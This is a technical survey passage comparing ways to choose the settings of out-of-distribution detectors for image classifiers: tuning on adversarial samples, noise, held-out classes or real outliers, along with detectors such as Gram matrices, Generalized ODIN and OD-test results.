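| Samples | Drop at early layer | Drop at late layer | TNR, weights tuned on FGSM | TNR, equal weights | TNR, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM samples | 4 | 1 | 99.3% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Outliers that mainly affect the early layer | 3 | 1 | 93.4% | 88.2% | 93.5% |
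| Outliers that mainly affect the late layer | 1 | 3 | 52.1% | 88.2% | 93.5% |

Adversarial tuning scores 5 points higher than equal weights on one kind of outlier and 36 points lower on the other. Neither difference is visible on the tuning set, because the detector catches 99.3% of the FGSM samples with either set of weights.

Some evidence suggests that real networks behave like this. Lee and colleagues compared the layers of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and listed LSUN, TinyImageNet and DeepFool samples as examples where earlier layers worked better than the final features. Adversarial tuning also worked well for LSUN and TinyImageNet with this network. Lee and colleagues did not list house numbers, the images on which adversarial tuning most often fails.

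FGSM and the shrinking of large photographs may both disturb the fine texture that early layers detect, while house numbers may differ from the training images mainly in content. This explanation is conjecture, because the measurements used DeepFool instead of FGSM and the list was only a set of examples. It also doesn't explain two results. With adversarial tuning, the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about one point on house numbers, and the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 failed on all three outlier datasets.

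Another possible cause is that FGSM samples are too easy to detect. The Mahalanobis detector separates them from familiar images with an AUROC of 99.6% or more in all six networks. If two groups are perfectly separable, many different sets of weights fit them equally well, and a few borderline images determine which set the regression produces. These sets may differ greatly in how well they detect real outliers. A detector with more settings can overfit more easily in this way, and Mondal and colleagues suspect such overfitting in their comparison of adversarial samples with noise and held-out classes.

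### Tuning on adversarial samples is not a defence against attacks

A detector tuned on adversarial samples may still be easy to fool deliberately. Tuning uses these altered images as substitutes for accidental outliers, such as an unfamiliar kind of photograph. Tuning on a fixed set of samples does not prepare the detector for an attacker who can adapt to it as well as to the classifier.

Detectors that perform well on natural outliers can still fail on adversarial samples. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors on adversarial samples and judged all the detectors inadequate. Only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, detected some of the attacks, and only with certain networks. They conclude that detectors tend to do well on either adversarial or natural shifts, but rarely on both.

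### Adversarial changes to synthetic outliers

Developers can also apply adversarial changes to outliers while training the network. In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, proposed a version of this that needs no real outliers. They generated about 10,000 images with BigGAN, an image generator trained only on the in-distribution data, using settings that produce unrealistic pictures. They then shifted each synthetic outlier x as follows:

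x̂ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ score(x))

where the score is the energy score, which is high for familiar inputs. FGSM makes a familiar image harder to classify, whereas this step makes an outlier look more familiar to the detector. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier for ten epochs, applying ordinary Outlier Exposure to these harder outliers. The aim is to tighten the boundary around the familiar data.

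Hein and colleagues had used a similar idea in their paper on ReLU networks, starting from noise images and altering them to raise the classifier's confidence.

Botschen and colleagues tested their method on eight outlier datasets. The table gives average FPR95 with the energy score, so lower is better:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 43.7% | 47.5% |
| Synthetic outliers, unchanged | 28.9% | 42.4% |
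| Synthetic outliers with random noise | 16.3% | 31.2% |
| Synthetic outliers with adversarial changes | 16.0% | 24.7% |

Adding random noise to the images produces most of the improvement over unchanged outliers. It accounts for nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-10 and about two-thirds on CIFAR-100, where the adversarial direction adds a further 6.5 points. Two of the eight test datasets are pure noise, which may favour methods that train on noisy images.

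Botschen and colleagues found that the single-step change consistently beat PGD, a stronger attack, and that larger changes improved detection only up to a point. Altering the familiar images as well made performance significantly worse, so they left those unchanged. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100.

Retraining is not always worth the effort. In the same experiments, the Mahalanobis detector with the ordinary classifier had an FPR95 of 17.0% on CIFAR-10, one point worse than the best retrained network. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where the detector had an FPR95 of 36.3% with the ordinary classifier and the best retrained network had 24.7%.

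## Tuning with no outlier samples

A developer without outlier samples can use a detector whose settings are all determined by in-distribution data. Alternatively, the developer can simulate outliers using noise or the training images and tune an ordinary detector on them.

### Gram matrices

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) looks for a mismatch between the class a network predicts and the activity in its layers. If the network labels an image "dog" but the activity differs from anything seen with training images of dogs, the image is probably an outlier.

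They measure this activity by how strongly pairs of channels are active together. Let F be a layer's output, with one row per channel and one column per position in the image. The Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the products. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions, for p from 1 to 10:

G⁽ᵖ⁾ = (Fᵖ (Fᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

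where the powers and the root apply to each entry separately. Higher orders give more weight to strong activations. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 0.3 at each of 100 positions in one image, and in another image both have an activation of 3 at a single position and 0 elsewhere. The ordinary Gram entry is 9 for both images. At order 10 it is about 0.14 for the first and still 9 for the second.

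The detector works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and group them by predicted class.
2. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry, at every layer and order.
3. For a new image, compare its Gram entries with the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range adds nothing. An entry outside adds its relative distance from the nearer limit, so with a range of 2 to 10, a value of 12 adds 0.2 and a value of 1 adds 0.5.
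4. Add these amounts up within each layer to get the layer's deviation δ_ℓ.
5. Divide each layer's deviation by its average on in-distribution validation images, and add up the results.

The total is

Δ(x) = δ₁(x)/E[δ₁] + … + δ_L(x)/E[δ_L]

and a high total means an unfamiliar input. The division in step 5 replaces the logistic regression of the Mahalanobis detector. It gives each layer a weight too, but the weight depends only on how much familiar images deviate at that layer.

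Sastry and Oore tested their Gram matrix detector on the networks that Lee and colleagues had trained. Its TNR at 95% TPR averaged 94.9% over 18 pairs of network and outlier dataset. On the same pairs, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 94.7% when tuned on same-source outliers and 86.2% when tuned on adversarial samples. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where adversarial tuning failed badly, the Gram matrix detector reached 80.8% on house numbers, 94.8% on TinyImageNet and 96.6% on LSUN.

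The detector does poorly on outliers that resemble the training data. When a ResNet is trained on CIFAR-10 and the outliers are CIFAR-100 images, the detector's TNR is 32.9%, about the same as the 33.3% for the top softmax probability. Its AUROC is clearly worse, at 79.0% compared with 86.4%. Sastry and Oore suggest that recording only minimum and maximum values is too coarse for such fine distinctions.

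The detector has no settings to tune on outliers, but outliers may still have influenced its design. Sastry and Oore compared several designs on the test outliers and argue that theirs is generally more robust than the others. Leaving out the division in step 5 lowers average TNR from 95.7% to 90.4% across 24 pairs, which include a further outlier dataset, iSUN. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with the ResNet, however, leaving it out raises TNR from 32.8% to 42.2%. Someone who had developed the detector on closely related outliers might have left the division out.

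### Generalized ODIN

*Generalized ODIN* changes the last layer of the classifier and retrains the network, so it is not a post-hoc method. Its starting point is a rule of conditional probability:

P(class | familiar, x) = P(class and familiar | x) / P(familiar | x)

An ordinary classifier estimates the left-hand side, because its training treats every input as familiar. If an outlier has a 10% chance of being familiar and a 9% chance of being both familiar and a dog, the ratio is 90%. The classifier's confidence in "dog" is therefore high, even though both chances are low.

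Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a ratio:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

The divisor g(x) is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the final features, so it lies between 0 and 1. The numerator h_i(x) measures how well the features match class i. In the most robust version, h_i(x) is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a learned vector for the class. The network trains on familiar images with the usual loss. After training, it classifies images as usual, and the detector uses the largest h_i(x) as its score.

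Nothing guarantees that h and g will behave like the two probabilities, and the paper concedes that there is no principled way to learn them without outliers. It argues that training can increase a logit by either raising h_i or lowering g. Raising h_i is easy for typical images, but lowering g is easier for unusual ones, so h_i should stay low for those.

The method keeps ODIN's image shift but chooses the shift size ε without outliers. It tries six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keeps the one that gives in-distribution validation images the highest total score after the shift. This criterion relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the shift usually raises outlier scores less than in-distribution scores, and does not measure the rise in outlier scores.

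Hsu and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis detector that needs no negative samples. It gives every layer the same weight and uses the same rule for ε. The table compares TNR at 95% TPR across all the regimes covered so far, using DenseNets:

| Training set and outliers | Mahalanobis, real outliers | Mahalanobis, adversarial samples | Mahalanobis, equal weights | Generalized ODIN | Gram matrices |
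|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 95.0% | 94.9% | 90.9% | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 97.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 90.8% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 86.6% | 87.2% | 82.0% | 93.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 82.5% | 62.2% | 43.3% | 77.0% | 89.3% |

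Hsu and colleagues trained their own networks, so small differences between their two columns and the others mean little. Gram matrices still have the best result in every row, without using any negative samples. For the Mahalanobis detector, tuning with adversarial samples worked better than equal weights in five of the six rows.

Generalized ODIN slightly reduces the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9% with the DenseNet and from 78.5% to 75.8% with a ResNet.

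A more serious limit is that Generalized ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector with equal weights, like Gram matrices, are good at detecting a different kind of picture but poor at detecting a new kind of object in a familiar kind of picture. Hsu and colleagues tested them on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and other images in 345 classes, with a classifier trained on photographs of 173 of the classes. When the outliers were sketches of new classes, Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 81.8% for the top softmax probability. When the outliers were photographs of new classes, Generalized ODIN had 69.8%, compared with 75.1% for the top softmax probability, and the Mahalanobis detector fell to 53.6%, close to guessing.

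### Noise images

Detectors such as ReAct and PLF still have settings that must be chosen, and noise images are the easiest stand-ins for outliers to make. Mondal and colleagues draw each pixel value from a Gaussian with a mean of 128, the middle of the pixel range, and clip the values to between 0 and 255. They try standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128 and choose between them the same way they choose the size of adversarial changes, by checking the tuned detector on fresh samples.

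As with FGSM samples, noise may be too easy to detect for the tuning to single out settings that also work on real outliers.

### Holding out classes

Mondal and colleagues propose using part of the training data as outliers. A CIFAR-10 network that never saw a ship during training should treat ships as unfamiliar. The full procedure is:

1. Pick M of the n training classes at random. These are the simulated outliers.
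2. Train a new network of the same design on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this N times with different random choices, which gives N networks.
4. For each network, draw S tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the retained and the held-out classes.
5. Search for the detector settings φ with the highest average AUROC over all networks and tuning sets.
6. Do all of this for several values of M. Draw fresh tuning sets, test the best settings for each M on them, and keep the M with the highest AUROC.
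7. Use the winning settings with the original network, which was trained on all n classes.

The quantity that step 5 maximises is

A(φ | M) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/S) Σⱼ AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j)

Averaging over several networks makes the result depend less on which classes were held out. With a single split, the settings might work only for the held-out classes, such as ships.

Step 7 assumes that settings chosen for the smaller networks also suit the full one. Choosing M involves a trade-off, because holding out few classes gives a narrow sample of outliers, while holding out many makes the smaller networks less like the full one. Expressing settings as percentiles of familiar activations, as VRA and PLF do, should help them transfer. In these experiments, however, ReAct's setting is an activation level, so it transfers well only if the smaller and full networks produce activations of similar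 size.

Training the networks takes the most computation. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried five values of M with ten random choices each, which meant training 50 networks. They trained 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each network design on ImageNet-1K, using the full set of 1,000 classes. They say each experiment takes about 30 minutes on a workstation. If that is the time to train one CIFAR network, training 50 takes about a day. They acknowledge that the method could require a lot of computation for large language models and for tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image.

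### Noise, adversarial samples and held-out classes compared

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors in all three ways. The table gives AUROC for three of them, averaged over six outlier datasets for the CIFAR networks and five for the ImageNet networks. Each cell lists the results of tuning on noise, FGSM samples and held-out classes, in that order.

| Training set and network | PLF (7 settings) | VRA (3 settings) | ASH (1 setting) |
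|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 |
| ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-V2 | 80.0 / 77.8 / 80.8 | 81.0 / 80.4 / 81.1 | 83.0 / 82.4 / 82.7 |

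Held-out classes gave the best average for PLF and VRA in every row, though sometimes by less than a point, but never for ASH. This supports the view that a detector with more settings can more easily fit quirks of artificial samples. The worst result was for PLF tuned on noise with the CIFAR-100 network. Its AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.8%, barely better than guessing.

The paper also counts how often each kind of tuning wins, but some of these counts are wrong. According to the text, held-out classes gave the best PLF result on all five outlier datasets for ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, but the table shows that they won on three and noise won on two. The table's tally also has errors, including a win for noise with ASH on ImageNet-200 that the scores do not support. Based on the scores, held-out classes won 22 of 27 comparisons for PLF, 17 for VRA and 4 for ASH. The general claim about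 detectors with more settings still holds, but it is weaker for VRA, where held-out classes won only 7 of the 15 comparisons on ImageNet networks.

Better tuning doesn't necessarily make PLF or VRA the best choice. ASH tuned on noise beat PLF tuned on held-out classes on all the ImageNet networks, and it didn't require training any extra networks. On CIFAR-10, PLF did much better than ASH, but KNN beat both, averaging 92.0% whichever way it was tuned.

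KNN also shows how much a single setting can matter. The paper's abstract describes the three kinds of tuning as comparable for detectors with few settings. For KNN on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, the results were:

| Outliers | Noise | FGSM samples | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 54.97% | 62.64% | 63.09% |
| NINCO | 65.22% | 79.67% | 79.87% |
| iNaturalist | 63.79% | 86.37% | 85.99% |
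| Textures | 95.33% | 97.07% | 96.91% |
| OpenImage-O | 77.50% | 87.02% | 86.90% |

The columns differ only in k, the rank of the neighbour used to measure distance. On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, tuning on noise scored 23 points lower than tuning on FGSM samples. Mondal and colleagues do not report the values of k. Noise images probably lie so far from every photograph that almost any k detects them, which would make the choice of k nearly arbitrary. With MobileNet-V2, the three kinds of tuning differed by less than 2 points on every dataset, but all three did poorly on iNaturalist, at 62% to 63%.

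### Held-out classes and given outliers compared

Most researchers still tune on real outliers. For example, *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's validation data, which includes outliers, to choose the settings of every detector it compares. Mondal and colleagues claim that tuning on held-out classes instead is "generally comparable" and causes no appreciable loss of performance.

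The claim holds reasonably well for near-OOD detection, where the outliers closely resemble the training data. Across five detectors and four training sets, tuning on held-out classes gave a higher near-OOD average than tuning on the given outliers in 12 of 20 comparisons. For far-OOD detection, where the outliers plainly differ from the training data, it gave a higher average in only 4 of 20, and in none of the ten comparisons on ImageNet.

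PLF had the largest far-OOD loss on ImageNet-1K, where its AUROC fell from 95.27% to 91.90%. The chance that it rates a randomly chosen outlier as more familiar than a randomly chosen in-distribution image therefore rose from 4.7% to 8.1%, an increase of about 70%.

The comparison slightly favours the given outliers, because OpenOOD tunes ImageNet detectors on images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test datasets. This overlap cannot explain the whole loss for PLF, however. The detector tuned on OpenImage-O scored 95.27% overall, so it must have averaged at least 92.9% on the other two datasets, even if it scored 100% on OpenImage-O. The version tuned on held-out classes averaged 92.4% on those two.

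Separating near-OOD from far-OOD results also shows what each kind of sample contributes. These are the AUROCs for PLF and VRA on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50:

| Tuning samples | PLF, near-OOD | PLF, far-OOD | VRA, near-OOD | VRA, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images | 71.2% | 93.4% | 67.8% | 92.0% |
| FGSM samples | 75.0% | 90.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Held-out classes | 78.1% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 91.9% |
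| Given outliers | 76.8% | 95.3% | 77.8% | 94.9% |

Noise was the best substitute for far-OOD outliers and by far the worst for near-OOD ones. Held-out classes come from the same collection of photographs as the training data, so they resemble near-OOD outliers. Mondal and colleagues expected that a detector tuned on these hard cases would handle easy ones too, but for PLF, even tuning on noise gave better far-OOD results than tuning on held-out classes. A developer who expects both kinds of outlier could tune on a mixture of noise and held-out classes, although the paper doesn't test this.

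The rule for choosing M is another weak point. It compares AUROC across values of M, but each value produces a different set of simulated outliers, and some sets may be easier to detect. On ImageNet-200, the main results for PLF and ASH match those for 10 held-out classes, which had the lowest test average of the four sizes tried. The best size would have raised the average by less than a point in both cases. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, PLF's average ranged from 85.1% to 87.3% depending on M, and the main result was 86.4%.

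### Simulating outliers without retraining

Other researchers simulate outliers from the network's own outputs or features, which avoids training extra networks. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this for a detector called FOLD. Its score measures how sharply the energy score curves as the final features change, and the curvature tends to be greater for outliers. Before computing it, FOLD divides the feature vector h by a power of its length:

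h̃ = h / ‖h‖^α

Setting α = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, while α = 1 keeps only its direction. On CIFAR-10, α = 1 gave the best AUROC, 92.5%, but on ImageNet-200 it reduced AUROC to 62.2%, compared with 88.7% for an intermediate value.

The self-tuning version, AutoFOLD, takes a labelled familiar image and deletes the logit of its correct class. If the logits are 9, 3 and 2 and the first belongs to the correct class, the top softmax probability falls from 99.7% to 73.1%. The classifier's output then resembles its output for an image it cannot identify. AutoFOLD picks the α that best separates the original images from their altered copies, which takes very little computation.

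Park and colleagues call the resulting settings near-optimal, which is true of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the two training sets for which they plot results against α. Across all four training sets, the average AUROC was 86.2% with self-tuning and 87.2% with manually chosen values. When they combined FOLD with ReAct on ImageNet-1K, self-tuning gave 83.9% and the manual value 88.0%. ReAct alone scored 87.2% there, so poor tuning more than cancelled the benefit of adding FOLD. Deleting a logit imitates only the classifier's uncertainty. It leaves the feature vector unchanged, so the vector's length, which α adjusts for, is still that of a familiar image.

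Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, alter the features instead. Their detector, LogitGap, subtracts the average of the second- to N-th-largest logits from the largest one, and N is its only setting. To choose N, they take 100 familiar images, mix the features of images from different classes, and add noise:

x_out = 0.3 x_i + 0.7 x_j + β · noise

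They keep the N for which the average of the lower-ranked logits differs most between these mixtures and the familiar images. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gave N = 88. But the mixing recipe has its own settings that someone had to choose, such as the noise weight β, which is 0.8 for the larger sets of classes and 0 for the smaller ones.

The same difficulty affects every kind of simulated outlier, because each has a setting to choose. Noise images need a standard deviation, FGSM samples need a size of change, and held-out classes need a value of M. Simulation replaces a decision about the detector with a decision about the samples, which helps only if the second decision is easier to make well or affects the results less.

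### Choosing a whole detector

The same problem arises in choosing between detectors. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *M3OOD*, automate this choice for classifiers that recognise human actions in video. M3OOD, which extends an approach from *MetaOOD* (2024), selects one of nine detectors, including the top softmax probability, ReAct, ASH, KNN and the Mahalanobis detector. It works in two stages:

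1. On earlier tasks with labelled outliers, run all nine detectors and record their AUROCs. Describe each dataset by features from a video network and by simple statistics such as colourfulness and amount of motion. Train a model to predict each detector's performance from these descriptions.
2. For a new task, compute the same description, predict the performance of all nine detectors and use the one with the highest prediction.

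M3OOD needs no outlier labels for the new task, but it does use outliers. The first stage requires labelled outliers from other tasks, and the description in the second stage covers the new test data, which is an unlabelled mixture of familiar inputs and outliers. A developer would not normally have such a mixture before deploying the classifier.

Qin and colleagues tested M3OOD on 12 combinations of familiar and outlier data, and it had the best average rank among 11 ways of choosing a detector. Its advantage was statistically significant against every alternative except ARGOSMART (p = 0.0625), which reuses whatever worked best on the most similar earlier dataset, and ALORS (p = 0.125), which works like a recommender system. With only 12 combinations, the test could easily miss a modest difference.

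The choice of detector can make a large difference. When the researchers split the classes of the Kinetics-600 video dataset into familiar ones and outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 35.8%, compared with 76.2% for the top softmax probability. On UCF101, another video dataset split the same way, the Mahalanobis detector was slightly better, at 97.1% against 95.7%.

However, most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad detectors. ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from their usual directions, averages 88.5% over the 12 combinations. A perfect selector, which picked the best of the nine detectors for each combination, would average 89.9%, only 1.4 points more than always using ViM. The top softmax probability averages 82.4%, and the Mahalanobis detector 79.1%. A developer could get most of the gain from one good default, but finding that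 default also takes labelled outliers from earlier tasks.

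## How results depend on which outliers were used for tuning

Developers who have real outliers for tuning usually get them from one or two sources, and could easily have had different ones. Researchers have measured how much the choice of outliers matters by varying the tuning outliers while keeping the classifier fixed, and by testing detectors on outlier datasets that were not used for tuning.

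### OD-test: adding a third dataset

Shafaei and colleagues introduced OD-test, their three-dataset evaluation, in 2018. They use the tuning outliers to choose both a detector's settings and its threshold, then average its accuracy over every compatible combination of datasets.

Familiar images and outliers count equally, so guessing is 50% accurate. The familiar datasets range from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and the outliers also include two kinds of noise. The usual test tunes and tests on the same outlier dataset, which allows 46 pairs of familiar and outlier datasets. Each pair leaves six or seven choices for the third dataset, which makes 308 triplets.

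Accuracy fell most for a plain binary classifier, a whole network trained to tell familiar images from the tuning outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but averaged only 68% accuracy when the outliers came from a third dataset. If it still accepted almost every familiar image, it flagged only about 36% of the new outliers.

Shafaei and colleagues found that accuracy was generally most overstated for the methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN has only two settings and did best on the larger and more varied images, though its average accuracy there was below 80%. The researchers advise developers to tune on outliers that are as varied as possible and to prefer methods that are less likely to overfit.

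Some of the loss may come from the threshold, which OD-test also sets using the tuning outliers. Suppose most familiar images score above 0.95 and the tuning outliers score around 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 separates them well, but it accepts every new outlier that scores 0.8, even though the detector ranks those outliers below most familiar images. AUROC would not reflect this error, and neither would TNR at 95% TPR, which sets its threshold using only familiar data. OD-test accuracies are therefore not comparable with the figures in most other papers.

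### Nine tuning datasets in turn

Gomes and colleagues used a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tuned three detectors on each of nine outlier datasets in turn and tested them on the other eight. The table gives average TNR at 95% TPR for the top softmax probability and IGEOOD, and lists the best detector for each kind of access.

| Tuning outliers | Top softmax probability | IGEOOD, black-box | IGEOOD, grey-box | Best black-box detector | Best grey-box detector |
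|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 52.5% | 65.6% | 65.3% | IGEOOD | ODIN |
| Chars74K (characters) | 55.0% | 71.4% | 73.4% | IGEOOD | IGEOOD |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.4% | 72.0% | 71.3% | IGEOOD | Energy score |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 63.4% | 68.0% | Energy score | ODIN |
| TinyImageNet | 53.0% | 63.5% | 65.5% | Energy score | ODIN |
| LSUN | 52.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% | ODIN | ODIN |
| Places365 (scenes) | 55.3% | 71.8% | 70.9% | IGEOOD | Energy score |
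| House numbers | 55.4% | 69.5% | 70.1% | IGEOOD | IGEOOD |
| Textures | 55.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% | Energy score | Energy score |

IGEOOD's average ranges from 63.4% to 72.0% with black-box access and from 65.0% to 73.4% with grey-box access. The top softmax probability baseline has nothing to tune, but its average still varies from 49.4% to 55.4% because each row uses a different set of eight test datasets. Its average is lowest in the noise row, where the test excludes noise, the easiest dataset for it to detect.

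The paper's results for individual datasets show how large this effect is for IGEOOD. With black-box settings chosen on iSUN, IGEOOD flagged 99.9% of noise images but only 35.8% of textures. With the same settings, an average over eight datasets that included noise but not textures would be (99.9 − 35.8)/8 = 8.0 points higher than one that included textures but not noise. The black-box results in the textures and noise rows, 71.4% and 63.4%, also differ by 8.0 points, so they are not evidence that either dataset is better for tuning.

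The same correction can be made for every row except iSUN's, and it reduces the black-box spread from 8.6 points to about 4. After the correction, CIFAR-100, Places365 and the character images are the best tuning sets, and TinyImageNet is the worst. Gomes and colleagues call the results consistent across tuning sets, which seems fair for detectors with only one or two settings.

This problem doesn't affect comparisons within a row, since all the detectors are tested on the same eight datasets. But the best detector changes from row to row. With black-box access, IGEOOD is best in five rows, the energy score in three and ODIN in one. With grey-box access, ODIN is best in four rows, the energy score in three and IGEOOD in two.

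The winner is never more than 3 points ahead of the runner-up, though, and all the results come from one trained network. When Gomes and colleagues retrained the network with five random seeds, the standard deviation of black-box IGEOOD's TNR on a single outlier dataset averaged about 8 points. Such narrow wins are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

### Changes of ranking and the number of settings

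Mondal and colleagues tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD, using a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18. For each test dataset, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of every detector's FPR95 across the tuning sets. Because each test dataset is plotted separately, the variation cannot come from a change in the mix of test data, which does cause variation in the IGEOOD table. The variation was sometimes large enough to change the ranking of the detectors. They conclude that detectors with more settings are especially prone to this variation.

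Their experiments with simulated outliers allow a rough check of this conclusion. For each detector, the table below gives the gap between the best and worst average AUROC after tuning on noise, FGSM samples or held-out classes. The gaps come from five combinations of training set and network.

| Detector | Settings | Average gap | Largest gap | Largest gap without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | 7 | 5.7 points | 13.3 points | 6.7 points |
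| VRA | 3 | 6.7 points | 15.4 points | 2.0 points |
| ReAct | 1 | 1.9 points | 3.9 points | 1.6 points |
| ASH | 1 | 1.4 points | 3.0 points | 1.2 points |
| KNN | 1 | 2.5 points | 11.2 points | 0.8 points |

PLF and VRA vary the most on average, but the number of settings only partly explains this. VRA varies more than PLF with fewer than half as many settings, and KNN's single setting once made a difference of 11.2 points. Noise caused all the gaps above 7 points. Without noise, the largest gaps increase with the number of settings, although five detectors and two kinds of tuning sample provide limited evidence.

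These gaps are large enough to change the detectors' ranking. On CIFAR-100, KNN ranks first when the detectors are tuned on noise, with an average AUROC of 81.5%, followed by ASH, ReAct, VRA and PLF. When they are tuned on held-out classes, KNN is still first, but PLF rises from last to second and ASH drops from second to last, although ASH's average barely changes. A comparison of only PLF and ASH could therefore rank either one higher, depending on the tuning samples.

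### What a detector reads can matter more

A more recent study suggests that the kind of information a detector receives can matter more than the number of settings. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ran a modern version of OD-test on 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted each detector in two ways:

- on half of an outlier dataset, then tested it on the other half
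- on all the other outlier datasets in the benchmark, then tested it on the same half as before

They call the difference in AUROC "inflation", because it is the part that depends on having seen the test source. Their reference detector, VarRatio, needs no tuning. It compares an input's distance to the nearest class with how much its distances to all the classes vary. Each table cell gives the AUROC after tuning with same-source outliers, then with outliers from other sources.

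| What they fitted | Number of fitted values | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| A constant that weighs the two parts of the score | 1 | 89.9% → 89.4% | 82.3% → 80.8% |
| A linear rule on 13 summary scores | 13 | 92.1% → 90.2% | 85.2% → 80.4% |
| A neural network on the same 13 scores | About 140,000 | 93.4% → 89.8% | 87.6% → 79.8% |
| A linear rule on all final-layer features | 342 to 2,048 | 98.9% → 91.7% | 94.5% → 74.7% |

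The linear rule on all the features worsens by far the most when outliers come from an unseen source, although it has many fewer fitted parameters than the neural network. Its FPR95, the share of outliers it misses, appears to be 5.0% on ImageNet but rises to 35.3% with an unseen source. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%.

Fitting can still help despite a large loss. On ImageNet, the linear rule beats VarRatio by 2.5 points on unseen sources, so outliers from other datasets helped. On CIFAR-100, it does 6 points worse than VarRatio, so a developer would have done better without the outliers.

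To test the effect of size alone, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores and enlarged the network that took them as input, from 13 fitted values to 540,000. Inflation on ImageNet rose from 1.9 to 3.6 points. They then went back to 13 fitted values but replaced the summary scores with 13 random combinations of the final-layer features, and inflation was 10.9 points.

Their explanation is that the features show which class an input lies near, while the summary scores do not. For example, a tuning set of plant photographs might lie close to the class "daisy". A rule that uses the features may then learn to flag any input near "daisy", which helps detect other plant photographs but not textures.

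They tested the explanation by giving a linear rule the distances from an input to every class, first in a fixed order and then sorted by size. Sorting hides which class each distance belongs to but changes nothing else. Inflation on ImageNet was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted distances. On CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8 points, and the fixed order had the higher inflation in all 17 networks and designs. These differences are good evidence for the explanation.

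For linear rules, Lee and Kang also derive a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the shift from the average familiar input to the average outlier in the test source, measured relative to the natural spread of the data. Let θ be the angle between this shift and the average shift of the other outlier sources. Then

loss = ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

The loss is measured in d′, the distance between the two groups of scores in standard deviations. If ‖Δ‖ is 2 and θ is 60 degrees, a rule fitted on the test source reaches a d′ of 2 and one fitted on the other sources reaches 1. For Gaussian scores, these are AUROCs of 92% and 76%. The formula needs only the samples used for fitting, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses on ImageNet. A developer with several outlier datasets could therefore estimate in advance how much d′ would fall if a rule fitted on some of them were tested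 on another, but the angle to a source cannot be calculated without samples from it.

More varied tuning outliers reduce the problem, as Shafaei and colleagues' advice suggests. With the class distances in a fixed order, fitting on four outlier datasets instead of one raised AUROC on an unseen source from 84.8% to 90.1% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, fitting on five instead of one raised it from 67.0% to 76.1%. In both cases, AUROC was still rising at the largest number of datasets available.

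Lee and Kang consider it sound to choose a single constant on the dataset OpenOOD provides for tuning, because they measured almost no inflation from doing so. But their constant has little influence. Tuning it this way gave 89.4% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.1% and 80.8% for VarRatio. The result may not hold for a setting such as the k in KNN, which can change AUROC by more than 10 points.

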